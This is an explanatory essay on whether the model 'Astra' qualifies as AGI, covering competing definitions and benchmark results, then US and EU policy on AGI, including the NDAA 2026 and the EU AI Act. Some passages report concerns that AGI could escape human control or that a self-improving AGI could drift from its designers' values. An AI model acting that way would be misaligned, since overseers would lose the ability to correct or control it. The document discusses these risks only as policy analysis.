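The most systematic check so far is AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, published on 10 September 2026. It collects Astra's published results and compares them with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

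Most of AGI Society's account is accurate, and its ARC-AGI-3 figures match ARC Prize's own. It quotes Brockman as saying of AGI, "I do think we're there", in the Stratechery interview. The published transcript doesn't contain that sentence, but Axios reports that he expressed the same belief at the press briefing. AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other models. Shortly after the two men's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a famous unsolved problem. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society doesn't fully follow its own advice, though, because the result it gives Astra for the imitation game comes from older models. It openly labels this result "prior GPT evidence".

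OpenAI reports uneven scores for Astra. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored lower on benchmarks that require carrying out tasks on a computer rather than answering questions: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

AGI Society also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, chose for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

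In the table below, "not shown" means that the evidence is insufficient, not that Astra has failed.

| Standard | Evidence available | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agüera y Arcas and Norvig:** a broad range of abilities that nobody directly trained | Astra formats contracts, drafts tax returns, lays out circuit boards and does mathematics | Met, but they said the same of the models of 2023 | Nothing |
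| **OpenAI's charter:** outperforms people at most paid work, with high autonomy | 41.4% to 72.6% on four benchmarks of computer tasks | Not shown | Trials of whole jobs against professionals, and a way to measure "most" |
| **Morris and colleagues, Level 2:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most mental tasks | High scores in several fields, but few comparisons with skilled adults | Plausible but not shown | An agreed list of tasks, with human percentiles for each |
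| **Hendrycks and colleagues:** 100% across ten mental abilities | GPT-5's 57% in 2025 | Not shown, and unlikely if written notes don't count as memory | Astra's ten scores, especially for storing memories |
| **ARC Prize:** learns everything people can learn, as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Not shown | A near-perfect score on the Standard harness, and tests of learning outside games |
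| **Marcus and Brundage:** eight of ten varied tasks | Results on unfamiliar games and on formal proofs, which bear on two of the tasks | Not shown | Attempts at the other eight |
| **Pennachin and Goertzel:** solves problems in many domains, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings | Broad ability, but no accepted evidence about feelings | Nobody can say | A test for feelings that both sides would accept |

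Legg and Hutter's formula would give Astra a score but no verdict, because it has no threshold.

In March, Huang told Fridman that he doesn't think Nvidia's chips will ever feel nervous, so he seems to deny that they can run AGI as the first book on the subject defined it. He also said that software had been superhuman at reading medical scans for years while the number of radiologists grew, because a job's purpose is not the same as its tasks. If he is right, good scores on tasks don't show that Astra meets the charter's definition. Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about economic benchmarks.

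### What the mixed verdict means

Further testing could fill some of the gaps in the table. Researchers could grade Astra on the ten mental abilities within weeks, or give it whole freelance projects. But no test result would settle whether notes count as memory, whether "most" work should be measured by wages or hours, or whether an AGI needs feelings.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the definitions from Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet as "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same quantity. If that is right, it makes no sense to count their verdicts as votes or average them, just as a doctor wouldn't average a patient's height, weight and pulse. A system might also get closer to meeting one definition without getting closer to meeting another.

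Several critics disagree with Huang and Brockman partly because they use a stricter standard. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities, and that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such a failure would rule out AGI by Walsh's standard, but not by the charter's or Google DeepMind's, which require only most work or most tasks. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test, because of the word "general", and notes that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of intelligence. ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress" toward generalisation but doesn't claim that it is AGI.

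Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Huang's announcement, but a weaker reason to conclude that Astra is not AGI, because that conclusion also requires a definition.

Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But in his first reaction to the model, which gleem quotes on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus says that multiple reports suggest a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated because Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the world in some of its best work, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. Astra did this when it wrote out the rules of the maze game.

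Forrester, a consultancy, thinks that AGI has arrived and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It points out that he helped write Hendrycks's definition and then turned to the ten tasks from his bet, several of which it thinks look more like superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage wrote their list at the end of 2024, before Hendrycks and colleagues published, so the dates don't support the accusation. Forrester is right that the list is demanding, though. It includes Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and hardly any human could manage eight of the ten tasks.

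### A replacement: Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Some researchers would rather drop the term AGI. In February, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) proposed a different goal for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). SAI means AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, is one of the paper's four authors.

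They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or important tasks humans can do. They then require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Legg and Hutter's definition fails because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Definitions based on people fail because, on this view, people aren't general. The charter's definition fails because testers would need an ever-growing list of jobs.

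The claim about people rests on examples such as chess. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human player ever, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and people don't notice other tasks because they can't do them.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what brains could do in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues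 are describing what people can do in practice. Neither point does much to weaken the usual definition of AGI, which requires only that a system can do what people can.

The argument for specialisation is more substantial. The "No Free Lunch" theorem implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, because the assumptions that help a method on some problems hurt it on others. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with limited energy does better by concentrating on a few tasks. If 1,000 tasks have to share 1,000 hours of training, each gets an hour. But this assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. An hour spent learning to read helps with hundreds of them, and language models gained broad abilities by training on a single task. The theorem also covers problems with no pattern at all, which nobody needs a machine to solve. The dispute therefore depends on how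 much useful problems have in common, which researchers can measure.

The word "important" in the definition of SAI is vague, so somebody has to decide which tasks count, just as somebody has to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. An advantage of SAI is that it is based on how fast a system learns a new task, which testers can time. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging by that standard, but they come from one family of games, so the verdict would again be "not shown".

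### Filling in the blanks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, keeps the term AGI but argues that no one-sentence definition of it can work. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks or with what tools. "Able to solve any problem" can't be met, because some problems, such as telling whether any given program will ever stop, have no general solution. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the No Free Lunch theorem.

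Majumdar's remedy is to treat AGI as a statement with blanks. A speaker has to name a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them, and a budget that covers computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The simplest measure is then an average:

average score = sum, over all tasks, of (how often the task occurs) × (the system's score on it within the budget)

A stricter measure is the highest score the system reaches on at least a given share of tasks, such as 90%. Suppose an office assistant scores 95 on routine letters and 40 on complaints.

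| Share of complaints | Average score | Score reached on at least 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 89.5 | 95 |
| **10.1%** | 89.4 | 40 |
| **50%** | 67.5 | 40 |

If AGI required a score of 80 on the stricter measure, one extra complaint in every thousand tasks would stop the assistant from qualifying. Majumdar proves more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. In this example, though, the average barely moves, and the stricter score collapses only because the assistant was exactly at the limit. A tester who reported the two kinds of task separately would see the weakness in advance.

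Majumdar also proves that no program, including a system examining itself, can certify without error whether any given system is an AGI. Testing on a sample of tasks can still be good enough, as driving tests are, even though it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

On this view, Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" is incomplete rather than false, because he filled in none of the blanks. Filling them in would also remove some apparent contradictions. For instance, Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure different things because they come from different harnesses.

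### Fixing the definition first

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June, proposes agreeing on a definition before judging whether a system meets it. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, tried the procedure on a claim much like Huang's, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's efficiency of learning. The result was undetermined under economic definitions because there was no evidence about how far the systems replace workers.

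The claim sounds stronger than it is because it combines a demanding comparison, "well-educated adult", with an easy requirement, "many tasks". The first phrase is Hendrycks's, but he and his colleagues require proficiency in all ten abilities. A system could meet the "many tasks" requirement even if it could not remember anything from the previous day. The exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, before Astra existed, and Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others would need to repeat it before anyone relied on it.

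He also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. OpenAI wrote the charter and sells Astra, so it has an interest in the verdict, and Brockman left certification to the users. An interested party can still write a good definition, but governments that rely on it should at least be able to contest it. The procedure can't make people agree. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to terms in politics and art that competent people keep disputing because the words are used to express approval as well as to describe, and he doesn't expect better evidence to end the argument.

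### Does a vague boundary matter?

A defender of the term can reply to all of these complaints that a vague boundary causes trouble only for those close to it, and that the direction still has meaning. Someone driving south from Munich to the Alps doesn't need to know exactly where the mountains begin. The question only comes up in the foothills, and even there nobody doubts that the Alps exist or that Munich is outside them.

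Pennachin, Goertzel and Legg had no exact threshold for AGI in 2007, but that hardly mattered because a chess program fell short of every version of the definition. The arguments about Astra are harder to settle, as one would expect if AI had come closer to the threshold. They don't prove that it has, since people also argued about much weaker models in 2023. An exact threshold matters most to people who attach consequences to it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when their contract made Microsoft's rights depend on AGI.

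The reply works best when the definitions agree, which they don't always do. If OpenAI trained Astra's successor on millions of hours of recorded office work, the new model would probably come closer to meeting the charter's definition, but it might only be more practiced, not more intelligent, by Chollet's definition.

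## The United States: from the 2016 White House report to the defence act for 2026

Governments, like OpenAI and Microsoft, have to decide what, if anything, should depend on AGI. The US government first answered this question at length in October 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AGI should make very little difference to policy for the time being.

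### What the Council meant by General AI

The Council defined "General AI", its main name for AGI, as a future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". The word "apparently" avoids Searle's question about whether a machine really understands anything. The definition is strict because it requires the "full range" of tasks. A system that outperformed people at most paid work could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it would not be a General AI if people still did one kind of mental task better.

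The Council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the narrow AI of 2016 from General AI. Narrow AI addressed separate problems, such as translation, image recognition and strategic games, and each seemed to need its own methods. Researchers therefore couldn't extend a solution to one problem into general intelligence, and decades of attempts had made little progress. Language models have weakened this reasoning, since one model can now handle many of these problems. People disagree about whether Astra qualifies as General AI.

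The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was "at least decades" away. A covering letter by two senior White House officials called it very unlikely within 20 years, or before 2036. But according to a footnote, expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The footnote also warned of a long history of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The 20-year forecast period ends in ten years, although Huang and Brockman would presumably say the forecast has already proved wrong.

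The Council treated automated decisions as a current issue, noting that AI was already making "consequential decisions about people", often in place of officials, and that this raised concerns about justice, fairness and accountability. It traced these concerns to two government reports on big data from 2014, before the recent excitement about AI.

### The argument that the policies are the same

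Some people fear that "super-intelligent General AI" could escape human control. The Council's conclusion about such systems didn't depend on whether these fears are justified, because the Council thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" near-term policies either way. Those policies were to address the security, privacy and safety risks that already exist and to fund research on longer-term capabilities. The Council also thought that dealing with the smaller risks was the best way to prepare for the larger ones.

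The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" and particularly welcomed the recommendation to fund long-term research. MIRI is one of the organisations most worried about losing control of advanced AI, so its approval is some evidence that the argument was not just a polite way to dismiss those fears.

The logic is sound for any measure that pays off in both cases. Suppose that closing security holes in government computers costs $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of damage by ordinary hackers. That is worth doing whatever the chance of AGI. Now suppose that another measure also costs $1 billion, but prevents $100 billion of damage if AGI arrives within ten years and does nothing otherwise. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the expected benefit is only $0.1 billion and the measure isn't worth its cost.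 If the chance is 5%, the expected benefit is $5 billion and it is. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the Council's reasoning holds only if nearly all the useful measures were of the first kind, or AGI was far enough away that the second kind wasn't yet worth the cost.

The 2016 argument depended largely on the second condition. Fears about a machine built in 2060 could be entirely justified without calling for any special measure in 2017. The argument is therefore weaker if AGI is near, and present forecasts differ widely on whether it is.

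### Which measures would differ if AGI were near

A lender should check its credit score for proxies and its staff for careless approval whether AGI is five years away or fifty, because being refused a loan is just as hard on Marta either way. Most of the Council's recommendations on security and privacy also apply in both cases, though some would be more urgent if AGI were near.

Other measures make much less sense unless AGI, or something beyond it, is a real prospect. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An effective ban would need inspectors and limits on research, which would be a waste if superintelligence were a century away.

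RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with the research organisation's vice president Jim Mitre, discusses two more examples. One is a government programme to build AGI first, on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The other is a moratorium on development until people are certain they can control the result. Mitre points out that the first might push China into a race and the second might let China get ahead. A government that believed AGI was close would have to choose one of these policies or something in between, and the 2016 argument doesn't help it choose because the two are opposites.

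| Measure | If AGI is decades away | If AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking automated decisions for unfairness** | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| **Securing government computers** | Worthwhile | Worthwhile and more urgent |
| **Tracking what the best AI systems can do** | Worthwhile, since it is cheap | Essential |
| **A crash programme to build AGI** | Mostly wasted | Arguable |
| **A moratorium or a ban** | Mostly wasted | Arguable |

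Mitre doesn't claim to know whether AGI is near. At a minimum, he wants the government to avoid being surprised, which means knowing what current systems can do and what that implies for national security. The Council also wanted federal agencies to monitor progress worldwide for early warning, so both support at least tracking AI progress. They differ on how much attention the possibility of AGI deserves. Mitre thinks the consequences would be so large that the government should work through its choices now, even without knowing when AGI might arrive.

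The Council's claim that managing small risks is good practice for managing large ones is also only partly right. It argued that fairness and safety are related problems because in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and produce evidence that they have succeeded. Auditing credit scores does teach someone a lot about testing and documentation, but it doesn't teach them how to stop a system that can break into another company's computers.

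### Today's models and tomorrow's in one defence act

Congress addressed AGI separately from other AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual act that sets policy for the Department of Defense. It became law on 18 December 2025. In a July 2026 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Of the others, one covers systems the department already uses and another covers systems that don't exist yet.

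Section 1533, "Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight", deals with the first group. It requires a team of officials to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security. The department must then use the framework to assess every "major artificial intelligence system" it has. A system is major if it meets three conditions:

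- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that is officially high-impact or whose compromise would seriously harm operations, assets or people.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military activities or ordinary functions such as personnel management and administration.

None of these conditions mentions how capable the system is. Suppose 600 personnel officers use a model to rank candidates for promotion, and a breach of the personnel system would do serious harm to the people in it. The department would have to assess the model even if it could do nothing else. A prototype AGI that 20 researchers were testing in a laboratory would not be a major system. It would have too few users, and the definition excludes anything used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation. (The team must also write guidelines for models the department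 is thinking of adopting, so somebody should look at the prototype before soldiers get it.)

Section 1535, "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", deals with the second group. It gives a committee of very senior officials six tasks:

1. Write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
2. Analyse where the technology is going, from current models to brain-inspired computing and new chips.
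3. Assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Study how advanced or general-purpose AI in the department's networks would affect commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, including ways for people to override it.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and prepare defences.

| | Section 1533 | Section 1535 |
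|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Models the department uses or may adopt | Mainly future systems, up to and including AGI |
| **Leader** | The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, jointly |
| **Other members** | Mostly officials responsible for information technology, AI, research and purchasing | The second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and others |
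| **Start** | By 1 June 2026 | By 1 April 2026 |
| **Main deadlines** | Framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 | Report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| **What the public gets** | No required publication, only briefings for congressional committees | The unclassified part of the report |
| **End** | 31 December 2030, with a successor | 31 December 2027 |

The committee on future systems has to report four months before the framework for present ones is due, and it ends three years earlier. Its members are also higher-ranking. This is very different from "little impact on current policy", although section 1535 requires only analysis and plans and doesn't restrict what anyone can build.

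The act doesn't define AGI. Lawfare says that people commonly understand the term as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking, which is close to the version of OpenAI's definition that covers only cognitive work. The missing definition does little harm for a planning committee, because no payment or right depends on whether a system is an AGI, and the phrase "approach or achieve" covers the disputed cases. The wording of the first task is odder because, read literally, it covers only systems more advanced than any that exist, so a system would no longer be covered once somebody built it. This doesn't matter much, since the fourth and fifth tasks also cover advanced AI that already exists.

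### From an AGI committee to an AI futures committee

Section 1535 began as a bill about AGI alone. On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced U.S. Senate bill *S. 2604* (2025), which would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress Docket's *S. 2604* describes a committee with the same co-chairs as the one in section 1535, much the same senior members and the same starting date of 1 April 2026. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the bill as a companion to S. 2296, the Senate's version of the defence act.

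The committee had its present name by the time House and Senate negotiators released their compromise text in December, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Its stated subject had also changed from "artificial general intelligence" to "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities", though four of its six tasks still referred to AGI. The broader wording lets the members plan for a very capable system without first agreeing that it is an AGI, which could take some time, as the argument over Astra shows.

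It is less clear whether the committee exists. On 3 March 2026, a month before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, about the committee's importance for competition with China. The letter is in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The department does not appear to have announced since then that it set up the committee or that the committee has met. The act doesn't require an announcement, so the department may still have met the deadline. If the committee started on time, it should have met at least twice by October, because it has to meet every three months. Outsiders will probably have no way to judge its work until the report due in January 2027.

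In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* in the U.S. House of Representatives that would go further. It would make preparing for AGI part of the department's regular AI work, which is not due to end in 2027.

### The White House accord on "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. First, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and will make sure that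 they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. Fourth, a committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law. Even without a law, the accord could have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that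 voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, including for companies that didn't sign.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials, and its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said it was considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Kupor opposes a broad slowdown because he thinks rival countries would not slow down.

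Auditing a model to make sure it doesn't hack anyone is sensible whether or not AGI is near, so the accord fits the 2016 argument better than section 1535 does. The accord also doesn't need a definition of AGI. Its four commitments apply to companies with "frontier models", the most advanced models of the day, so OpenAI has promised to have Astra audited whether or not it is an AGI. A frontier model is defined by comparison with other models, whereas AGI is defined by comparison with people. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and isn't one now, although it is as capable relative to people as it was then.

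In the accord's title, "Super Intelligence" is the government's new name for AI, not a term for something far beyond AGI. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits. A week earlier, he had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

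The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence". The definition in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives set by people. The formula that turned Marta down predicts defaults for a lender, so it probably qualifies. A federal loan programme that used it would then have to call it Super Intelligence in its reports, although it is far from superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

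Sanders and Casar proposed their ban six days before the order, and they used "superintelligence" in something like Bostrom's sense. Under the order's definition, the same ban would cover credit scores. The definition may also cause confusion in the Pentagon's report on AGI. If the department follows the order, it will call AI in general "Super Intelligence" and treat AGI as an unusually advanced kind of it, whereas researchers normally consider superintelligence more advanced than AGI. The department already has a Super Intelligence Office, which Soldier Systems (2026) describes as responsible for getting AI tools to troops. The steering committee, however, keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, because an executive order can't amend a statute.

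The definition may change again. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition that reflects what today's most advanced systems can do. It doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress can enact it. Arnold & Porter warns that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing AI laws cover. If Congress replaced the present definition with one written for frontier models, those laws could stop covering a simple credit score, though lenders would still use it to reject applicants.

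## The European Union: from a disputed paragraph to a separate chapter

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. The first version, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), has a short subsection (5.5) on "Potential longer-term concerns". The group begins the subsection by admitting that its members found it "highly controversial" and could not agree on it.

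The experts wrote that all current AI was "domain-specific" and needed skilled people to specify its targets exactly. They named three future developments that might do great harm: AI that has experiences, AI that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. All three seemed "to belong to the very distant future", but the group wanted to keep them in view and to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty.

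In a footnote, the experts explained the worry that an AGI might build a more powerful successor, which might build another. Even if designers had carefully given the first AGI human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived every round of changes. The experts added that this worry did not apply to existing systems, including those that learn from experience.

The group suggests in the main text that the probability may be very low, but qualifies this in another footnote, noting that nobody can scientifically calculate the probability of an event so rare that it may never have happened.

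### What was left by April 2019

The consultation had received more than 500 comments when it closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of a subject on which commenters contradicted each other. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, recalls that its members were just as divided. They discussed this point more than any other and were still arguing about it in the last hour of their last meeting.

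The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They keep the heading of the disputed subsection and a few sentences under it.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Position** | In the first chapter, with the ethical principles | Near the end, in a list of examples |
| **AGI** | Named in the main text, with an explanation of how it might escape its designers' intentions | Named only in a footnote, with no explanation |
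| **Likelihood** | Perhaps very low, and very distant | Some people see AGI as a long-term concern, but many others think it unrealistic |
| **Recommendation** | Keep the risks in view and fund research to reduce the uncertainty | Keep the risks in view and reassess them regularly |

The group also moved its other "critical concerns", such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens, to the same list, but it removed the explanation only for AGI.

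Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had helped to write the longer-term passage, complained in an op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some of the proposed text, shared his disappointment and quoted his harsher judgement that the substance on such risks "has been destroyed". The final version does include a call for regular reassessment, so "ignore" is too strong, but it does not explain what the worry about AGI was.

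Klöver and Fanta suggest in the title of *No red lines* that industry was responsible, and they count 26 industry representatives, including those from lobbying associations, among the 52 members. They have good evidence for this in the case of the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out altogether. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to draw these up. Metzinger told the two journalists that industry members then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. In slides dated 19 March, Metzinger (2019) had already noted that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

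The dispute about AGI seems to have been different. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the longer-term concerns stayed in. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought this was no reason to leave them out. Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, opinions often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. She had organised the process and might be expected to defend it, but the journalists' account supports her here. The members mostly accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but disagreed about whether AGI was a real one.

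The group's rules also favoured a short, vague passage. The group adopted documents by consensus, and any member could publish a dissent instead of signing. Nobody did, so Metzinger and his opponents all signed the same footnote.

### Rules based on use

The guidelines were voluntary. In June 2019 the same experts recommended that the EU consider binding duties for AI that could significantly affect people's lives, such as keeping records that auditors could check. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules while governments elsewhere mostly relied on ethics guidelines and recommendations.

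The proposal adapted the EU's way of regulating products such as lifts and toys. A manufacturer states what the product is for, tests that it is safe for that purpose and puts a CE mark on it. Most of the AI Act's duties likewise depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act bans a few uses and treats others as high-risk.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Employment includes sorting job applications. Essential services include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and estimating whether a person will repay a loan. A company can argue that its system poses no significant risk because, for instance, it only does a narrow clerical task, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, including those used for credit scoring.

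A lender with a very simple formula might also be exempt, because the Act covers only "AI systems", which must infer how to produce their outputs. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines mention logistic regression, the method behind Marta's refusal, in a passage about techniques that fall outside the definition. But the passage is about mathematical optimisation, and the guidelines don't bind courts, so it is unclear whether credit scores are exempt. An exemption would be odd, since Annex III names credit scores explicitly. To avoid the doubt, suppose that Marta's lender has replaced its formula with a machine-learning model trained on bank transactions.

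The lender would have to check its training data for biases and check whether the data represent the people it will score. Under strict conditions, the Act allows the lender to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The system must keep logs so that someone can later trace an error, such as a clerk typing 60 instead of 0.60. The staff who supervise the system must understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and have the power to overrule it.

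If the lender refuses Marta, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so she would still have it if a loan officer made the final choice. Article 22 of the GDPR is harder to apply to such cases.

### Why the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models

A language model has no single intended purpose, and nothing in Annex III describes a system that can draft letters, write software and explain chemistry. In April 2021 this looked like a small gap, because few people outside the industry had used OpenAI's GPT-3 and most AI products on the market still did one thing.

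National governments noticed the gap before the public did. A draft they discussed in November 2021 already mentioned general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council of the EU proposed extending some of the existing high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, rather than creating new rules for them.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier. A few weeks after an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung held a discussion titled *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?* The host said that ChatGPT had turned Europe's efforts to regulate AI "on its head". In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers used the models.

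France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly because they feared the law would burden young European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December the negotiators compromised on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. These duties became Chapter V of the Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

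Lawmakers could therefore adopt Chapter V without settling the 2019 argument about AGI. Even those who thought AGI unrealistic could vote for the chapter, because ChatGPT already existed and the draft law barely covered it.

### A credit tool and a frontier model

Chapter V requires the developers of all general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. (The Act relaxes some of this for open-source models.)

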